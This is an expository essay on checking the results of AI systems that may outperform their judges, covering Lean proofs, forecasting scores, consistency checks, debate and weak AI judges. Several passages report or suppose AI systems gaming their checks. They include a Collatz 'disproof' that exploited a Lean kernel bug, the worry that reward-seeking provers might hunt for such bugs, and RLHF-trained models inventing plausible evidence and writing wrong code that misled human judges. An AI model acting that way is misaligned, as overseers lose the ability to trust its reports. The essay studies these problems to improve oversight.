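AI auditors can't replace true labels. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), three AI models reviewed disputed human judgments about which of two chatbot replies was better. All three gave the same verdict on only 48% of the pairs. One model confirmed 191 errors, but all three confirmed only 38, mainly because some were stricter than others.

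### Weighing annotators by their reliability

The simplest way to improve an answer key is to ask more people and take the majority answer. Volkov and colleagues point out that this removes random errors but not systematic ones. They cite a finding that one expert label is better than the average of ten crowd labels when the categories are hard to tell apart, such as similar bird species.

A better method is to estimate how reliable each annotator is. Beyer and colleagues used a classic version by Dawid and Skene, which estimates the true labels and the annotators' error rates together. It can start from the majority's labels and count how often each annotator disagrees with them. It then gives more weight to the reliable annotators, recalculates the labels and repeats the process until the labels stop changing.

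For example, suppose one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others 60%. The first says yes, and the others say no. If yes and no are equally common and the errors are independent, the odds in favour of yes are

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\times\left(\frac{0.40}{0.60}\right)^2\approx 8.4$$

so yes is right with a probability of 89%, although it lost the vote. In a check against labels from five experts, this method gave Beyer and colleagues better labels than a simple majority did.

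The method has to judge reliability by agreement, so if most annotators share a misconception, it will treat the few who know better as unreliable. Goldberg's attempt to identify the best psychologists by how closely they agreed with the group failed. Adding the model as another annotator doesn't solve the problem, since a model that copies common mistakes would receive a high weight.

### Settling the disagreements

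Comparing a model with a person takes far fewer true labels than measuring the accuracy of either, because only the cases where they disagree can affect the difference in their accuracy. In 1,000 of the yes-or-no cases from the first example, the model and the teacher disagree on 140. The model is right on 95 of these and the teacher on 45. The model therefore gets 50 more of the 1,000 cases right, a lead of exactly 5 percentage points, and experts have to examine only the 140 disputed cases to find it.

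The experts should not know which answer came from the model, because they may trust a colleague more than a machine, or the reverse. When GPT-4o disagreed with Kisel and colleagues' new labels for an image, their annotators reviewed the competing labels without knowing where each had come from. In roughly half of the disputed cases with a single label, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. The first round of relabelling had been careful but had still left many mistakes.

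Experts also make mistakes in these reviews. If they settle each of the 140 disagreements correctly 80% of the time, they will award 85 to the model and 55 to the teacher, and the model's lead will shrink from 5 points to 3. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because experts who share the teacher's misconceptions will side with the teacher on cases where the model was right, even if they don't know which answer is whose.

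Reviewing only disagreements also leaves shared mistakes in the answer key. Beyer and colleagues kept the original label without review whenever all the models they used to propose labels agreed with it, as they did for about half the images. An uncorrected mistake doesn't affect the comparison between a model and a person who both made it, but it overstates the accuracy of both.

Evidence from outside the image can settle a case when the image alone can't. One ImageNet photograph was labelled as a Saharan horned viper, a snake that looks almost identical to the American sidewinder. Volkov and colleagues traced the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah, which established that the snake was a sidewinder. In medicine, later outcomes can also settle cases, as the tissue samples and years of follow-up did in the prostate study.

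Outcomes give a fair comparison only if researchers collect them regardless of what the human experts concluded. Suppose 100 patients have cancer. Radiologists find 80 of the cancers, and a model finds 75 of those 80 plus 15 that the radiologists missed, for a total of 90. If doctors biopsy only the patients the radiologists flagged, the records will show 80 cancers. The radiologists will appear to have found all of them and the model 94%, when the true figures are 80% and 90%. To avoid this, researchers also have to follow up the patients flagged only by the model, and at least a random sample of those flagged by neither.

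## Which superhuman results can be checked by someone less skilled?

To find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, a person could try the primes in order and would succeed at the 24th, which is 89. Checking that $89\times 97=8{,}633$ takes one multiplication and doesn't require knowing how anyone found the factors. As the numbers get longer, finding the factors quickly becomes much harder than checking them.

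When a task is like this, a weak judge can recognise a superhuman result. Choosing a chess move is mostly not like this. A beginner can see who won a game, but to confirm that one move in the middle was the best available, the beginner would have to play about as well as the engine. The available checks also differ in how much they establish:

| Check | What the less skilled person does | What a pass shows |
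|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Reads the statement and runs a proof checker | The statement is true |
| Recomputation | Repeats a calculation | The proposed answer reproduces the known data |
| Experiment | Tries out the product | It works under the conditions tested |
| Later outcomes | Waits, then scores many predictions | The predictions were accurate on average |
| Consistency | Compares answers to related questions | Very little, although a failure proves an error |
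| Teaching | Studies the system's choices, then takes a test | People can learn some of what the system knows |

### What a proof checker does

A *formal proof* is one that has passed an exhaustive check, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer generally does the checking because there are so many steps (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians. An author writes a statement and its proof in Lean's language, and a small part of Lean, the *kernel*, accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Checking the proof takes no mathematical insight because each step is tiny.

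Until recently, people had to translate proofs into this form by hand. Hales gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, whose proof took about 20 years of human work to translate and came to 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the AI proof of that hypothesis has 17.4 million lines. A computer can check that much code, though no person could sensibly read it.

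Checking a proof by computer lets people accept a theorem that no human understands. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation is as hard as finding the best solution. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that the proof came with Lean code, but that apparently nobody had understood the proof yet. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, called its central construction "alien craziness" and found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

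The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture a month later could hardly have convinced anyone without a computer-checked proof in Lean. The conjecture concerns polyhedra, flat-sided solids such as the cube, in any number of dimensions. It held that the number of edges needed to travel between any two corners never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some researchers expected this to be true and others false, while most would not have bet either way. A vote among experts would therefore not have settled the question. No one can build the counterexample and count its edges either, since the smallest one apparently has $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions. Huiberts believes the result because of the Lean proof, without having looked at the argument.

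Experts' understanding of a proof gives a second, partly independent reason to believe it. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis published in 2009. It implies that for yes-or-no questions about random data, quantum computers have no very large advantage in how much of the data they need to read. Aaronson hadn't yet understood the AI's proof, but he believed it because Lean had verified it and experts had gone through it, four of whom had already written an exposition. In 2019 he had blogged about an earlier human proof, which turned out to be wrong.

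### What people still have to read

Lean can confirm that a statement has a proof. People have to judge whether it is the statement they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone might write that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n\ge 3$,

$$a^n+b^n\ne c^n$$

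This statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Lean would therefore reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof. For example, if the author tried to exclude zero but required $a$ to be both greater than 0 and less than 1, no natural number would qualify, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

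The code may also prove less than the paper that comes with it. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that had Lean code, Xena found about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did. In one case, the paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, while the main theorem in the code is one of the paper's corollaries. Someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code would have thought the code verified the proof of the conjecture.

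The skill needed to check a theorem therefore depends more on the length of its definitions than on the difficulty of its proof. A student could learn in an afternoon what the polynomial Hirsch conjecture means. The statement of the Hodge conjecture is much harder to check, because writing it in Lean takes over 10,000 lines on top of Lean's standard library. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. According to Xena, nobody is known to have carefully checked all of them. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

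Another limit is that the formal proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An AI that translates a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, it is still proved, but someone studying the written version may learn a faulty argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen also prove that no general procedure can guarantee a faithful translation, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical language is harder than problems that computers provably can't solve.

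Morrison (2026) explains in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that OpenAI published two disproofs of the conjecture, which concerns the possible shapes of four-dimensional spheres, but a Lean version of only one. The Lean version is enough to settle the conjecture, but it doesn't verify the other proof, which uses tools Morrison helped to invent. Morrison is now inviting people to formalise that proof too. This caution is reasonable, because OpenAI has retracted three papers from its October release over a sign error, and none of them had been checked in Lean.

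### Can a false proof get through?

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance, that passed Lean's proof checker in July 2026 by exploiting a bug in its kernel. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The supposed disproof also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, because that version had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

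An AI system rewarded for proofs that pass might look for bugs in the proof checker, much as agents have tampered with other scores. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says this worry has remained theoretical and that he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit Lean without being explicitly told to. He nevertheless built con-leche, a checker that has been formally proved correct, with a great deal of AI help. Mathematicians used it to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) says that Lean now includes four checkers besides its official kernel, so a false proof would have to get past all of them.

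The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends treating unreviewed AI proofs as potentially malicious. The procedure is:

1. A trusted person writes a file that contains the theorem's statement, with a gap where the proof should be.
2. The AI submits a file with the same statement and a proof.
3. A program called comparator builds the submission in a sealed environment and confirms that the two statements match exactly, including every definition they use.
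4. Several checkers go through the proof, and comparator confirms that it assumes nothing beyond the permitted axioms.

If the trusted person misunderstood the theorem, these steps won't reveal the mistake. The procedure can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the mathematician behind Xena to look at the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he finished on one with 96 processor cores.

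*Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) raises the more philosophical objection that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is "basically an appeal to authority". This is true, but most mathematicians already accept most theorems on the authority of other people. Lean's authority is easier to test, since anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check and get the same answer. But they can't learn from the check why the theorem is true.

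### What a solved problem shows about other tasks

Open problems provide an unusually strong human baseline. The people who tried them were specialists who chose the problem themselves, had years to work on it, could consult anyone and could make their reputations by solving it. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Kalai (2026) recalls organising a public collaboration in 2010 that failed to settle the conjecture. The physicians in Microsoft's study were a much weaker baseline because they spent only minutes on each case. Nobody finds a valid proof of thousands of steps by luck, although a guess about whether a conjecture is true will be right half the time.

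So an AI that proves such a theorem has done better on that problem than everyone who tried it. But people might still have proved it without the AI. Aaronson thinks they would very likely have proved his conjecture given some more years, and many AI proofs build on human work, as in Morrison's example.

The result is much weaker evidence about other problems, because the published successes are selected from a larger set of attempts. Thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had also tried other major problems without success. If a company tries 1,000 open problems and publishes only the 50 it solves, readers can't tell its success rate. Testing only on open problems also favors the AI over humans, because by definition no human has solved them. The comparison leaves out all the problems that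 people have solved and the AI might not.

Success at proving theorems doesn't carry over even to closely related tasks. Moshkovitz called the Unique Games paper "horribly written" and complained of irrelevant citations, so a system that had outdone every mathematician on the problem was worse than most of them at explaining the solution. Developers can also train AI to prove theorems using automatically checked answers, so one would expect it to be further ahead there than in work that nobody can score.

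### Recomputing an answer and testing a product

Some results are easy to check because the answer must match data everyone already has. Widely used US cryptography standards rely on elliptic curves whose "seed" numbers came from the National Security Agency without explanation, and some people suspected a backdoor. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that an internal Claude model had found the origin of the seeds in under half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Human searchers had been following an NSA employee's recollection that they came from a joke phrase. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

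A person can check this by running the generator and comparing its output with the published seeds. Each seed has 160 binary digits. Even if a search tried a trillion wrong explanations, the chance that any of them would produce a given seed by accident is about

$$\frac{10^{12}}{2^{160}}\approx 7\times 10^{-37}$$

A match therefore shows where the numbers came from. It also makes a backdoor much less plausible, but that conclusion depends on what the NSA could have done with such a generator.

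An experiment is slower and gives a less certain answer, but it can test a product even if nobody understands the design. In November 2026 OpenAI reported laboratory tests of proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2, one of its general-purpose models. Each protein was meant to bind to a chosen target molecule, and a technician can measure binding without being able to design the protein. There was evidence of binding across five targets, and about 11% of the designs worked.

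The tests show that the model can design proteins that bind, but without a human figure to compare with the 11%, we can't tell whether it does so better than people. In a fair comparison, the same laboratory would also test human specialists' designs for the same targets, without knowing who had made each design. Specialised models also helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the result isn't due to GPT-6.2 alone. And a protein that binds in the laboratory may still be useless as a medicine.

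### Scoring predictions against what happened

A weather forecast needs no expert to grade it, only someone who looks out of the window the next day. A single forecast proves little, since rain after a 70% forecast is consistent with many other probabilities. Over many forecasts, the usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared distance between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

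$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 80%, 60% and 10%, and only the first one happens. The score is

$$\frac{(0.8-1)^2+(0.6-0)^2+(0.1-0)^2}{3}=\frac{0.04+0.36+0.01}{3}\approx 0.14$$

Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event's true probability is $q$, a forecast of $p$ has an expected score of $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$, which is lowest when $p=q$.

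Showing that one good forecaster is better than another takes many questions. Suppose an AI correctly gives each of a set of events a probability of 70%, while a human expert says 60%. Measured by squared error (the Brier score), the AI's expected advantage is $0.1^2=0.01$ per question, but the difference on any one question is either 0.07 in the AI's favour or 0.13 against it. Researchers would need about 520 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the advantage with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Questions about the same election are correlated, so ten of them provide much less evidence than ten independent questions.

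Skill at explaining a field doesn't guarantee skill at predicting it. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions drawn from 4,760 scientific events between January 2024 and March 2026. For events after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 picked the technical approach that would succeed in 79% of multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. But when asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, it was right only 49% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the scores have probably changed.

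In the same study, the models also proposed their own solutions, which another model graded. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the score for how specific the proposals were rose from 2.9 to 6.2 out of 10, while the score for matching the method researchers later used rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. A proposal can be good without matching that method, so the low score doesn't prove the ideas would have failed. But a less skilled judge could easily mistake the extra detail for foresight.

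Waiting for outcomes also can't help with a decision that has to be made today, and it can mislead when the forecast affects the outcome. If a trusted AI announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. The forecast would then get a good Brier score even if the bank had been sound.

### Finding contradictions

A judge can sometimes detect an error without knowing the right answer or waiting for the outcome. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening and, when asked separately, a 50% chance of not happening. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%, so at least one is wrong by 10 percentage points or more.

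Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. They look for questions whose correct answers must stand in a known relation, then test whether the model's answers do. They began with Leela, the self-taught chess engine, which rates a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). A beginner who can't judge a position can still see that some pairs of positions must have the same value. If there is only one legal move, for instance, playing it can't change who is winning. They ran 200,000 tests of the first kind below and 400,000 of each of the others:

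| Change that should make no difference | Ratings differ by over 0.05 | By over 0.25 | By over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the engine's recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging White's and Black's positions | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Small contradictions were common and large ones very rare. (The first row is high partly because each test compared several versions of the board and counted the largest difference.) In one master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but once that move was made, it put the chance at 0%. Letting the engine search eight times as far cut the number of failures to between a third and a seventh of what it had been. An algorithm that Fluri and colleagues used to search for bad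 cases found up to nine times as many of the larger failures as random testing did.

None of this undermines the evidence that Leela plays better than any human. A contradiction proves that a system makes mistakes, but the best player in the world can make mistakes and still win. To compare Leela's consistency with people's, researchers would have to give the same paired questions to human players, who would very likely contradict themselves too.

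The language models of 2023 did much worse at forecasting. Fluri and colleagues counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities such as sports records only move one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
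| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires that $P(A\mid B)\,P(B)=P(B\mid A)\,P(A)$, because both sides are the probability that $A$ and $B$ both happen. Suppose a model answers 60%, 40%, 30% and 50% for these four probabilities, in that order. The left side is then 0.24 and the right side is 0.15. The researchers took the square root of the difference, 0.09, which gives a violation of 0.3. Because of the square root, a difference of only 0.04 counts as a strong violation, so the last row is stricter than the first two and its high rates aren't directly comparable with theirs.

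People often disagree about the right legal decision, and some outcomes can't be observed, because a suspect who stays in jail has no chance to reoffend outside. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether each should get bail. They then made the records better or worse and asked again. For 78 suspects, or 5%, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Anyone can see that at least one of those two decisions is wrong without knowing what the right decision was.

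Passing these consistency tests proves far less than failing them. A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question never contradicts itself on opposites, rewordings or Bayes' rule, but its Brier score is 0.25, the same as that of someone who knows nothing. An engine that rated every chess position as a draw would pass all four chess checks. Consistent answers can also all rest on the same false belief.

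Training a model to pass the checks could make them even less informative. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the first forecasting check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, while violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. That increase is too small to show a real trade-off, but there was no sign that fixing one kind of contradiction fixed the others.

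### Can people learn something from the system?

If a system has learned something that people don't know, it may be possible to teach it to them, and their improvement would be evidence that the system had learned it. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, which learned chess by self-play. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns, which they called concepts, connected with its choice of moves. They kept the concepts that a second network could learn from examples and that seemed to go beyond what appears in human games.

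Four of the world's top grandmasters then took a three-stage test. They first chose moves in positions that illustrated a concept, then saw the moves AlphaZero preferred, and finally tried new positions based on the same concept. All four did better in the last stage than in the first, which suggests that even players this strong could learn from AlphaZero.

The study is small, and practice with this type of puzzle may explain part of the improvement. A more basic problem is that AlphaZero's own choices served as the answer key. The grandmasters learned to predict what AlphaZero would play, which made them better at chess only if AlphaZero was right in those positions. Its record against other engines makes that likely, but the puzzle scores don't test it, because they would have risen in the same way if AlphaZero had been wrong.

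Results that don't depend on the teacher are more convincing. For example, backgammon players who adopted TD-Gammon's opening move succeeded in tournaments. If players had failed to learn from the program, that would have been much weaker evidence against it than their success was for it, because some of its skill may consist of calculations too long for any person to carry out.

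## Can a weaker judge say which of two answers is better?

In March 2016, AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where a move of that kind was thought to give the opponent too much territory. One commentator called the move very strange, and another thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's network trained on human games assigned a probability of about one in 10,000 to a person playing it. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move. If someone had asked the commentators whether move 37 or a conventional alternative was better, they would probably have chosen the conventional one.

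Trusting the machine whenever it does something strange isn't safe either. Three days later, in the fourth game, AlphaGo misjudged one of Lee's moves, then played several odd moves that were real mistakes, and lost.

In Go, the result of the game eventually shows when the judges were wrong. For many other questions, such as which of two research plans is more promising, there is no score or proof, and no outcome arrives in time to help. Consistency checks can expose some errors, but they can't show which of two consistent answers is better. A person or AI model has to judge the answers directly, and may understand the question less well than the system that answered it.

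### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

A judge can also make the opposite error to the commentators' and approve a wrong answer because it looks right. Training can make this error more common. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and reinforcement learning then trains the first model to give answers with higher predicted ratings. An answer can earn a higher rating by being better or by being more persuasive.

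*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small language models of the time. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers knew the right answers because several people had answered the reading questions without a time limit, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

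The judges assessed 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after RLHF. They were paid more when they were right. For the reading task, the researchers tried two rewards, one learned from ratings of similar arguments and the other from general chatbot preferences. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which is roughly how the students checked them.

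| | Judges approved a wrong answer | Judges' verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, reward from chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. In the first row, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time.

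The trained models invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The judges spent as much time as before or slightly more, so they had not become lazy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less, so the flawed reward was the likely cause.

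People had only three minutes with a passage that takes perhaps a quarter of an hour to read, and they would have made fewer mistakes with more time. Limiting their time is a reasonable way to imitate a large gap in skill, but the exact percentages are weak evidence about today's models or careful experts.

### Does it help to answer first?

AI judges can also be convinced by wrong answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small language model solve school maths problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on those judgments. The model had to answer with little step-by-step reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

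The gap between acceptance and accuracy has a simple limit. If a model is right with probability $a$, and the judge accepts wrong answers with probability $f$ and rejects right ones with probability $r$, then

$$\text{share accepted}-a=(1-a)f-a\,r\;\le\;1-a$$

A judge can overrate a model only by approving its mistakes. This model was right 20% of the time, so the judge could overrate it by at most 80 percentage points, and did so by 74. When Zhou let the model reason at length, it was right about 84% of the time, and the judge overrated it by only 9 points.

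Other judges were fooled too. Gemma, a judge from a different developer, accepted 76% of the wrong answers before the training and 92% afterwards. Even when three judges from different model families all had to approve an answer, 55% of the wrong answers got through in one training run, and 65% on average over three. Judges can be fooled even without training the model that writes the answers. When Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each problem and kept the one the judge liked best, the judge's confidence rose sharply, but the chosen programs were correct only 29% of the time, compared with 27% for a single attempt.

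The remedy that worked was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one under review. When the judge was only told to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72% of the wrong ones. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%, even though the other answer was visible throughout. The judge could already solve these problems with about 93% accuracy, but when it was only told to recompute, the answer under review had influenced its calculation.

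Committing to an answer first helps only a judge who can do the task. Suppose a judge finds the right answer with probability $s$ and accepts only answers that match its own. It then accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, which happens at most $1-s$ of the time. But it also rejects a right answer whenever it fails to find it, so it rejects 7% of right answers at $s=93\%$ and 90% at $s=10\%$. A commentator who had first written down his own move would have rejected move 37 with more confidence. In Zhou's programming experiment, committing first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

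Training on a judge's verdicts doesn't always inflate the judge's approval. When Zhou repeated the maths experiment with a Gemma model, three of five training runs inflated it.

### How much work can a weak judge save?

A judge that makes mistakes can still be useful if experts correct for those mistakes. Suppose experts can establish the truth about a few answers at great expense, while an AI judge can assess any number cheaply. The experts could measure the judge's bias on their small sample and subtract it from the judge's verdicts on a much larger one. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the most this method can achieve.

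Let $s_j$ be 1 if answer $j$ is truly good and 0 otherwise, and let $\tilde s_j$ be the judge's verdict on it. "Good" can also mean better than a rival answer, so the result covers comparisons of two answers. With $n$ expert labels and $N$ further verdicts from the judge, the corrected estimate of the system's score is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(s_j-\tilde s_j\big)$$

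The first term is the judge's average verdict, and the second is its average error on the answers that the experts also assessed. An improved version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method of this kind does better, and that it still needs at least a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the expert labels that would be needed without the judge, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. They also prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the system's answers, so such a judge can save at most half of the expert labels, however many verdicts it gives.

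Take 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, and three judges who each give a correct verdict on 900 of them:

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Expert labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Finds half the mistakes | 50 of 100 | 50 | about 800 |
| Finds every mistake | 100 of 100 | 100 | about 560 |

The first judge is right 90% of the time but useless. The third is as good as a judge that makes 100 mistakes can be, yet half of its rejections are false alarms, so the experts know only that a rejected answer has an even chance of being wrong. The better the system, the fewer real mistakes there are to find, so even a small number of false alarms can outnumber them.

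Tests on a large multiple-choice exam and on chatbot conversations agreed with the theory. Using the judge usually reduced the number of labels needed by less than half, and often by much less. The main exception was when leading models judged a far weaker one.

Without expert labels, a weak judge can also rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks two systems by comparing their answers with its own. Both systems get the same 80 right. System A also gets 5 of the other 20 right, for a total of 85, and system B gets 15, for a total of 95. On those 20 questions, the judge marks correct answers as wrong and wrong answers as correct, so it gives A 95 and B 85. Dorner and colleagues prove that the order always reverses when every system correctly answers all the questions that the judge does. If the errors are independent, as in the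 earlier example with the teacher's labels, the judge still ranks the systems correctly.

The limit of one half doesn't apply when judging is easier than answering. Under the theory, a judge that makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the system can reduce the number of expert labels by up to a factor of 20. Designers can therefore help most by making the judge's task easier than the system's.

### Judges that share the system's mistakes

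AI judges tend to prefer systems that make the same mistakes as they do. To measure this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, then $\kappa=0.09/0.18=0.5$, so they share many of their mistakes. The full version of this measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

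Nine models then judged the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model got 41%. After the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy, all nine judges still gave higher marks to models that resembled them.

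A panel of judges from several developers is less independent than it looks. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. This fits the failure of Zhou's three-family panel. The evidence is only a correlation, and the models are now old, so the trend may have changed. But anyone who relies on several AI judges should measure how often they are wrong on the same questions.

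### Critiques and smaller questions

A judge who can't find a mistake may still recognise one when someone points it out. This is the idea behind *critiques*, in which a second model looks for flaws in an answer. For example, a programmer who missed that a program fails on an empty list can confirm it in seconds after reading the critique. Earlier studies found that AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes made up problems.

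Breaking a question into parts that the judge can handle also helps. Someone who can't assess a 300-page report might check each chapter's summary against the chapter, then check the overall summary against the chapter summaries. But errors accumulate. If the conclusion depends on 20 steps and the judge has an independent 95% chance of assessing each one correctly, the chance of assessing all 20 correctly is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

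*Debate* tries to avoid this by having two systems argue opposite sides, so the judge has to check only the step they disagree about. Suppose two systems give different totals for a list of 1,024 numbers. Each must also state the totals of the first and second halves. Since their overall totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half. They then do the same for that half, and so on. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and a judge who could never have added up the whole list can look at that number and tell which system was wrong.

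Few real questions split so neatly. A long argument may contain a flaw that the honest debater can sense but can't locate, so the debater can't show the judge which step is wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and some have designed forms of debate meant to reduce it. Many questions also require weighing points that are all true, and the dispute is about how much each one matters.

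### When does a critic help?

Early experiments on debate often asked the judge questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. Debate sometimes helped, but the advantage shrank when judges could also read the passage, so some of the benefit came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked. A judge facing a superhuman system, however, may have all the evidence and still not understand it.

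*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges that could see everything. A strong model solved a problem and defended its solution, and a second copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the same judge also worked without the critic, hearing only from the model that wrote the solution. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known answers.

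They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which averages two marks, one for identifying right solutions and one for identifying wrong ones. For each of these categories,

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{correct identifications}}{2\times\text{correct identifications}+\text{false alarms}+\text{misses}}$$

If 70% of the solutions are right, a judge who approves all of them gets 0.82 for the right ones and 0 for the wrong ones, an average of only 0.41. These were the results:

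| Task | Stronger model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
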